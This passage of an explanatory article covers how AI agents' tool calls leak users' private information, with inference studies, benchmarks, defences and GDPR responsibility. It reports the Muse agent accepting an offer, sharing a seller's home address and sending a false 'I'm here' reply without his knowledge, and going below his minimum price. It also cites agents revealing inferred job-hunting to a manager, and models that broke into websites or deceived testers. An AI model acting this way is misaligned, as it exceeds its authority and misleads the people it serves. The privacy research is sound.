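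A language model wrote each person one task each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. The tasks left out identifiers and unrelated sensitive information. An agent then carried them out with real tools on 25 MCP servers. The 4,000 runs produced 67,950 calls, or about 17 per run. A model playing the observer had to answer all 17 questions about the user from the calls. For comparison, it also answered them without the calls.

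| Calls the observer saw | Correct answers | Average out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.97% | 3.1 |
| One server's calls in one task | 24.24% | 4.1 |
| All calls in one task | 26.25% | 4.5 |
| All calls in four linked tasks | 32.77% | 5.6 |

One task's trace gave the observer between one and two more correct answers than guessing would. A single server could get much of this advantage from its own calls. In a comparison that gave each server's calls the same weight throughout, seeing one server's calls raised accuracy 6.29 percentage points above guessing, and seeing the rest of the task added another 3.09.

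Most of the signal came from the arguments. With only the tools' descriptions and the order of the calls, the observer scored 14.53%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the arguments raised the score to 27.71%, and adding the results instead raised it to 24.54%. With both, the score was 26.25%, slightly lower than with arguments alone. Duan and colleagues note that results can include alternatives that do not describe the user, such as flights they never took.

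Location tools were among the most revealing. The observer did best with servers for geocoding (turning addresses into coordinates), flights, web search, weather and time. It answered 31.86% of questions correctly for shopping tasks and 23.25% for health tasks, so a rule that protected only medical tools would miss much of what servers can infer.

Analyzing the whole set of traces with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the observer cost $46.49, just over a cent per trace. Three other models scored between 25% and 28%, so the result does not depend on one observer.

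### Reading PrivacyTrace's percentages

The observer named the user's religion correctly 50.03% of the time and their citizenship 57.73% of the time. It could also be right by guessing common answers, so these figures don't show how often the calls revealed the information. China and India account for just over half of the population that the synthetic users represent, so an observer that named one of these countries whenever it was unsure would often be right. Guessing a common religion, or "none" for a health condition, would also often be right.

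Duan and colleagues also let the observer decide which attributes it could infer from the calls. It chose 17% of them and inferred 45.9% of those correctly. An advertiser might be happy with that accuracy, since a wrong guess does it little harm, but a false belief about a user's health or religion could be as harmful to the user as a true one.

The users' behaviour is also synthetic. The model that wrote the tasks had read each person's full profile, so the tasks may reflect a person's religion or income more closely, or more stereotypically, than real requests would. But these users had only four tasks each, while real people may use an agent for years. It is unclear which difference matters more.

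It is also unclear how much the observer could infer if each call contained only the arguments its task needed. The calls followed the protocol, but Duan and colleagues did not remove unnecessary arguments, so some of the observer's success may come from ordinary over-sharing. Running the observer again on the same calls without those arguments would show how much.

The observer recovered an exact identifier in only 35 of 16,000 attempts, and 34 of those identifiers were names. This low rate offers limited reassurance because the people were invented, so nothing in a shopping task could reveal their phone numbers, and the observer could not look them up. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents can identify someone by combining weak clues, none of which identifies the person alone, with information from elsewhere.

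Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, studied a public dataset of 100,000 phone users in Japan whose publisher had hidden the real coordinates and dates. They identified the city as Nagoya by comparing where the users were concentrated with population maps, and found the dates by matching quiet days to public holidays. A few points, or a home and a workplace, were often enough to single out one user's trace, though naming that user would take further information. Phones also record positions far more often than most people ask for directions, so a map service would usually have less data.

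### Recovering the request behind the calls

A server might try to infer what the user has just asked rather than build a lasting profile. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IntentMiner* with a language model that infers each tool's purpose from its description, refines the guess using the arguments and checks it against the results. The model then combines these inferences into one request. At best, the inferred request matched the real one in about 85% of judgements by other models.

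That is far above PrivacyTrace's 26%, but the task is much easier because a tool call is meant to express what the user wants and reveals their religion only by accident. When a user asked for upcoming events about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the server inferred that they wanted a list of future Azure events. In a medical case, the agent sent the user's blood pressure, cholesterol and prediabetes as arguments, so the server only had to read them.

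Yao and colleagues describe a better example of inference but do not test it separately. One call looks up normal blood pressure and another requests low-sodium recipes. Neither mentions an illness, but together they suggest that someone is managing high blood pressure. The test data contains few cases like this, since only 204 of its 11,300 dialogues include the word "health". The test server also handles every call in a request. If the two calls went to different companies, neither company could make the connection alone.

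### Inference from network traffic

An internet provider sees less than a tool server. It usually cannot read an agent's searches or the pages it opens, but it can often see which websites the agent contacts and when. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested what this reveals about people who run a research agent on their own computer. The agents tested contacted roughly 65 to 145 domains per query on average, depending on the agent and the dataset.

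The researchers simulated a week of use by synthetic people with 32 traits each. After seven sessions, the observer typically inferred 12 to 14 traits with high accuracy, and 19 in the most exposed cases. Base rates explain much of some high scores. Veteran status, for instance, scored 0.90 out of 1, but guessing that someone is not a veteran is usually right. The researchers also wrote some of each person's traits into the prompts, openly or by implication.

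In PrivacyTrace, by contrast, the observer learned nothing useful from tool descriptions and the order of calls, probably because a tool's name is less specific than a domain name. A call to a tool named "search" doesn't reveal a topic the way a visit to a fertility clinic's website does. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a method that works even on encrypted traffic between a user and an agent. It recognises which agent the person is using and, over time, infers their likely occupation.

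A website can also infer facts about a user from the links their agent follows. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies a site that offers an agent links on different topics and records which ones it follows. The agent never sends any private text. The site's reconstructed profiles scored 0.80 on F1, which combines the share of facts found with the share of claims that are true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four existing defences, including one that filters data going into and out of tools, lowered the score by at most 0.03. Unlike PrivacyTrace's observers, this site arranges its content to elicit information about the user, so the result does not describe an ordinary shop or news page.

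### When the agent combines the clues itself

Sometimes the agent itself combines pieces of information and passes on the conclusion. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for help with a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job and writes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

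Qiao and colleagues built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 cases of this kind. Each case has a sensitive conclusion that no single tool result supports, but that two to five results together do. The task needs all of those results but not the conclusion. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the conclusion in 88.6%. The leak rate rose from 78.7% when the clues came from two tools to 93.4% when they came from five.

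The researchers designed every case to contain such a conclusion, so 88.6% is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use. They also examined only the agents' final answers, not the arguments of later tool calls. But an agent that has worked out that its user is job-hunting could also put this in a search query, and the server that receives the query would not have to infer it.

This leak is hard to stop with access controls because each tool result is harmless and necessary for the task. Privacy prompts helped only a little. With the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, the average leak rate stayed above 86% with each of three prompts. With reasoning on, the best prompt lowered it to 69.8%. Training one model on examples of safe and unsafe answers cut its leak rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases.

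### Remedies and the evidence for them

Duan and colleagues suggest making queries vaguer, exposing less of each call's content, keeping traces for less time and separating a user's sessions. They tested none of these on PrivacyTrace, but other studies offer some evidence.

A platform could separate a user's sessions by assigning a new random ID for each task. In PrivacyTrace, linking four tasks raised the observer's score from 26.25% to 32.77%, so perfect separation would remove less than half of the 14.8-point advantage over guessing that linked traces gave the observer.

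Using a new ID for each session might not work perfectly, because the calls themselves can link sessions. *PlanTwin* (2026) proves a limit on this linking for agents that send a cloud model a limited description of local data. Suppose the details visible in two sessions can take *N* equally likely values. An observer is then at most *N* times as likely to report a match when the sessions concern the same thing as when they do not. The limit is 100 for a city chosen from 100 and 100,000 for an address chosen from 100,000. A new ID does little to prevent linking if every route starts from 14 Mill Lane. If the sessions have no details in common, the observer cannot link them this way.

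None of these studies tests the effect of deleting records sooner. The closest evidence is from Jeong and colleagues, whose observer accurately inferred 6 to 10 traits for most people after three sessions and 12 to 14 after seven. A company that deleted its records sooner would have less to combine. But analysis costs only about a cent per trace, so the company could analyse the calls before deleting them and keep the profile.

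**Vaguer queries.** In Mohammadi and colleagues' test of speculative calls, using more general phrases nearly halved the observer's success. *PromptPET* (Yang, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to hide details in real chat messages from an agent's provider. Adding plausible false details, then filtering their effects out of the reply, protected privacy better than removing or generalising the true ones. However, the study examined messages one at a time and did not test an observer that compares many.

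Location is harder to disguise. *Privacy Without Losing Place* (2026) points out that random noise can shift a user's position so far that nearby restaurants fall outside the search area. It proposes sending a rough distance and direction from a public landmark instead. When Mishra and colleagues tested three ways of blurring their Japanese traces, settings strong enough to protect people made the data unusable for analysis, while milder settings left much of the pattern intact.

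Jeong and colleagues had the agent run a false query alongside each real one. The observer's median accuracy fell by 24.3% for traits related to work and by 8.1% for demographic traits, but did not change for behavioural ones. Decoys also use time and bandwidth, and may leave the user with a false profile. Visiting fewer sites looked more promising. When the agent visited only 10% of the usual domains, the observer reconstructed prompts much less accurately, while a model rated the agent's reports almost as highly as before (8.54 against 8.55). Yao and colleagues also propose decoys, along with encrypted computation and a trusted relay that hides the user's identity, but test none of these.

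Liang and colleagues had the agent download every page a site linked to, then choose among the copies locally. The site could no longer tell which page the agent wanted, and the profile score fell from 0.80 to 0.39, but the agent had to fetch more than four times as many pages. A weather agent could similarly download the forecast for a whole region and read one town's entry on the user's device. This wouldn't work for booking a taxi, because the company has to know which address the user chose.

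## Whether the user's permission is enough, and who answers for a leak

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without telling him, Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer his home address and agreed to a pickup. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reconstructs the evening from a message Muse later sent Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and wrote several times. At 9:27 Robb's account sent the buyer an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating.

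David Singleton, of the Muse team, said he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar cases, Meta had found that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

A more complicated explanation emerged in October. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story (Grantham-Philips, 2026), reports that Robb learned the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse use his Marketplace profile. An updated version of the story adds that he had put his pickup address in a template for Muse's replies to buyers. He had still expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Meta acknowledged a separate error, in which Muse suggested that Robb would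 take $100 less than his minimum for another item, but did not comment further.

Robb had permitted some sharing of his address, which he gave Muse because anyone who agreed to collect the keyboard would need it. But he had not accepted the offer or the collection time. Sellers normally decide separately whether to accept the price, whether to give a particular buyer their address and whether they will be at home. "Always allow" left all three decisions to Muse.

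### What the GDPR counts as consent

Robb lives in Canada, but suppose the same sale had taken place in Dublin. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, a company relying on consent must be able to prove it, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

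The burden of proof matters because users and companies disagree about what users agreed to. In a separate dispute described by Grantham-Philips, Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages. A Meta spokesman replied that this integration was "entirely opt-in" and required the user to enable two settings. Aten said he had not granted those permissions. An outsider cannot tell who is right, but if Meta relied on consent under the GDPR, it would have to show that Aten had given it.

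Tapping "always allow" is an affirmative action. It may also be a free choice, if the agent works properly for people who approve each action instead. The requirements that consent be specific and informed are harder to meet.

The Court of Justice explained what "specific" consent means in its 2019 *Planet49* ruling. Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing advertising cookies. The court held that consent must relate to the particular use of data and that a company cannot infer it from a person's wishes about something else. Pressing the button to enter the lottery therefore did not show agreement to the cookies. By the same reasoning, letting an agent manage a listing does not clearly show that the seller agreed to share their address with strangers before accepting an offer.

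Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines, consent is informed only if the person knows at least who will use the data, which data they will use, and for what purpose. If other companies want to rely on the same consent as controllers, the request must name them too. Connecting a calendar in March therefore does not give informed consent to a tool call in November that sends an appointment to a weather company the user has never heard of.

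One approval can cover many later tool calls if its terms are narrow enough. "Send my city to this weather company whenever I ask for a forecast" specifies the data, the recipient, the purpose and the occasion. "Always allow" fails because it leaves most of those terms open. The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent, so a narrow permission could remain valid for years.

Withdrawing permission also does not necessarily remove data that has already been shared. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. OpenAI tells users that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT does not automatically delete chats, files or memories that contain its information. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses unlawful, but the person can then demand erasure if the company has no other legal basis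 for keeping the data. Article 19 requires the company to notify everyone who received the data of the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An agent's provider therefore needs to record which tools received what data.

### Too many prompts, and the contract as an alternative

If general permission is too vague, the agent could ask before each tool call. Li and Xu estimate 5 to 20 calls per request, so someone who makes ten requests a day would face 50 to 200 prompts. At five seconds each, answering them would take about 4 to 17 minutes a day.

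The GDPR's preamble says that electronic requests for consent should not disrupt a service unnecessarily. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines describe "click fatigue", in which people see so many requests that the warnings lose their effect. The guidelines leave companies to find a remedy.

Companies can also make a more basic argument, that most of this processing does not depend on consent. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, gives the contract with the user as the legal basis for processing prompts and other content to provide a response, and lists location among the types of data processed for this purpose. For some personalisation, such as suggesting topics, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests instead. On this view, "always allow" is a customer's instruction and need not pass the test for consent.

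That is a good argument for sharing data the task requires. A buyer can't collect a keyboard without the address, and asking the seller to consent to the disclosure would add nothing once they have accepted the offer and the time. But the Court of Justice held in the 2023 Meta case that the contract covers only what is indispensable to the service. In the Dublin sale, Meta could probably justify giving the address to a buyer whose offer the seller had accepted, but it would struggle to justify giving it to someone whose offer the seller had never seen.

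A practical compromise is to attach conditions to a standing permission, such as "give a buyer my address once I have accepted the price and the time". Robb would then have answered one question per sale. He later gave Muse a similar rule, never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. But Muse might not follow it, since it went below the minimum price he had set. Software outside the model could enforce the condition by withholding the address until the seller pressed "accept".

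### Who is responsible in three set-ups

A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions, under a contract that Article 28 requires. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. Companies that decide together why and how to use data are joint controllers. Regulators look at who actually decides which data to use, who receives it and how long to keep it, rather than relying on the label in a contract.

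**A company deploys an agent.** Suppose a travel agency builds a booking agent on an OpenAI model. The agency is the controller because it decided to use an agent and what to use it for. OpenAI is normally its processor. OpenAI's consumer policy doesn't cover content that OpenAI processes on behalf of business customers, including API users, and OpenAI refers them to their customer agreements instead. A hotel that receives a booking under its own terms is a separate controller. A translation service that uses the text only as the agency instructs is another processor, and OpenAI would need the agency's authorisation to bring it in.

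The agency cannot pass the blame to its software or its staff. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision among the threats from agents. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in 2024, though the case concerned wrong information rather than privacy. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

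Companies can also check what their agents send more easily than consumers can. OpenAI says authorised administrators in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces may have access to records that include requests sent to an app and information about the responses.

**A consumer uses a hosted assistant.** The household exemption usually covers a person who asks ChatGPT about the weather or has Muse sell a keyboard, but not the company that supplies the assistant. That company is the most likely controller because it chooses the model and which tools to offer, attaches the metadata and decides how long to keep the logs.

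Two rulings by the Court of Justice weaken a defence the provider might raise, that the user set the purpose, connected the account and typed the address. In 2018 the court held that a German training company was jointly responsible with Facebook for data about visitors to the company's Facebook page, although the company had no access to their personal data. In December 2025, in *Russmedia*, it held that an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in an advertisement that an anonymous user had posted.

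The third ruling, *Fashion ID* (2019), involved the situation most like a tool call. An online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which made visitors' browsers send data to Facebook even if they never clicked the button. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. An AI provider that connects its assistant to a weather company is in a similar position, but has more influence over the data sent than the shop had, because its model writes part of it.

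It can be hard to tell whether a tool provider is a processor or a controller. OpenAI's policy lists "search and shopping providers" among the vendors that handle data only on OpenAI's instructions, which would make them processors. It also mentions search and shopping partners that handle information under their own terms, which would make them controllers. A user who sees only the finished answer cannot know which kind of company received the query. OpenAI describes what these partners receive as information "you share", although in a tool call the model may have chosen the words and the user may never have seen them.

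When a person runs an agent at home and the model also runs on their own computer, the tool provider is usually the only party with duties under the GDPR, and only if the GDPR applies to it.

Many people who run their own agents rent the model from a company. If that company acts only on the user's behalf, it is a processor under the GDPR, and the user has no duties under that law. The company must still keep the data secure, but nobody has to justify sending a clinic's name to a weather service.

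The household exemption has limits. The Court of Justice refused it in 2003 to a Swedish woman who had written about fellow church volunteers on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A user could also lose the exemption if their agent posted a friend's address on an open forum, or if it ran the user's business. If Robb had been in Dublin, it might have been debatable whether the exemption covered even his keyboard sale, since he reviews technology for his audience and was trying Muse as an experiment.

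| Set-up | User or deploying company | Company that supplies the model or assistant | Tool provider acting under its own terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company deploys an agent | Controller | Usually a processor | Separate controller |
| Consumer uses a hosted assistant | Usually exempt | Probably a controller, perhaps jointly with the tool provider for the transmission | Controller for its own use of the data |
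| Person runs an agent at home | Usually exempt | None if the model is local, perhaps a processor if it is rented | Controller for its own use, if the GDPR applies to it |

These roles determine who pays compensation. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim it. If several companies took part in the same processing and share responsibility for the damage, the person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can settle the shares among themselves. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions. The claimant must prove actual damage, so a seller frightened by a stranger at the door has a clearer claim than a patient whose clinic's name is recorded in a weather company's log. The damage need not be serious, as the Court of Justice ruled in May 2023.

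### People who never agreed

A user's permission cannot replace the consent of other people whose private information is in the user's mailbox, as it is in most mailboxes. Veronica Rivera, an assistant professor at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent that reads its user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, though they may never have agreed to it.

The user's contract with the provider can't authorize the processing of a friend's data either. Article 6 of the GDPR allows processing for a contract only if the person concerned is a party to it, and a friend who sends an email has no contract with the provider of the recipient's assistant. The provider would have to rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the friend's. Those interests might justify finding the time of a dinner in the friend's message. If she also wrote about her chemotherapy, the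 only realistic basis for using that part is her explicit consent, which nobody has asked for.

Ordinary webmail has the same problem, because it also stores emails from people who never accepted its terms. But webmail mostly stores an email and shows it to the recipient, while an agent can copy a sentence from it into a request to another company.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents* of 4 December 2026, connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access to private data on an unprecedented scale. The DPC added that people who write to the agent's user are likely to know nothing about the agent.

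Several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents extracted from private messages, but committed not to after the DPC told them that this would not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also committed to the DPC that they would not train on special category data, and the DPC is still in discussions with them. It did not name the companies.

The statement is chiefly about model training, and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes the issues it raises as specific to that use. The commitments would not stop an agent from reading a friend's message and sending her address to a map service. The DPC says only that it and other European regulators will continue to assess other problems with agents. Still, its reasons for objecting to training apply in part to tool calls, because the friend doesn't know about the map request either.

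### What regulators have done so far

In the United States, the FTC is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI violated consumer protection law. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had issued subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency sent them on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC requested marketing material, details of privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

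The FTC's inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models broke into websites or behaved deceptively in tests, not complaints about tool calls. It could still matter for tool calls because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company promised that its agent would ask before sharing an address and the agent did not, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive without deciding who was a controller. The subpoenas only gather evidence, and the FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

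European enforcement against agents is harder to find. A software vendor's blog has described GDPR fines over agents in March 2026, but that account is unconfirmed, so companies should not treat it as a precedent. In December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced a set of commitments, not a fine. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, reviews its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025, before Meta launched Muse. The DPC expects to see more cases that involve agentic AI, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

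### The ruling that would settle responsibility

A ruling by the Court of Justice would bind courts and regulators throughout the EU, while a fine from the DPC would bind one company, which could spend years appealing. The most useful case would concern a consumer who connects a calendar to a hosted assistant and chooses "always allow". The model then sends the name of the consumer's clinic to a weather company that acts under its own terms. The court would have to decide whether the assistant's provider is a controller for that disclosure, alone or jointly, even though the consumer made the connection and no employee saw the tool call.

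If the provider is a data controller, it needs a legal basis for sending the clinic's name and must design the assistant to send only what the forecast requires. If it is not, the household exemption probably means that nobody is responsible for sending the data, and the weather company is responsible only for what it does with the data.

The earlier rulings make the first outcome more likely. The provider's best counter-argument is that it cannot predict the wording of a call, because the model writes each one afresh. The shop, by contrast, could have found out in advance what it was passing on, because the "Like" button sent Facebook much the same kinds of data about every visitor. But under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use data is responsible for it whether or not it knows the contents, and the training company was responsible for data it could not see.

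Such a case could begin with a claim for compensation in a national court, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. It could also begin with a company's appeal against a DPC decision. The judges would probably have to rule separately on the "always allow" setting, because a provider can be the controller and still have valid permission for the call.
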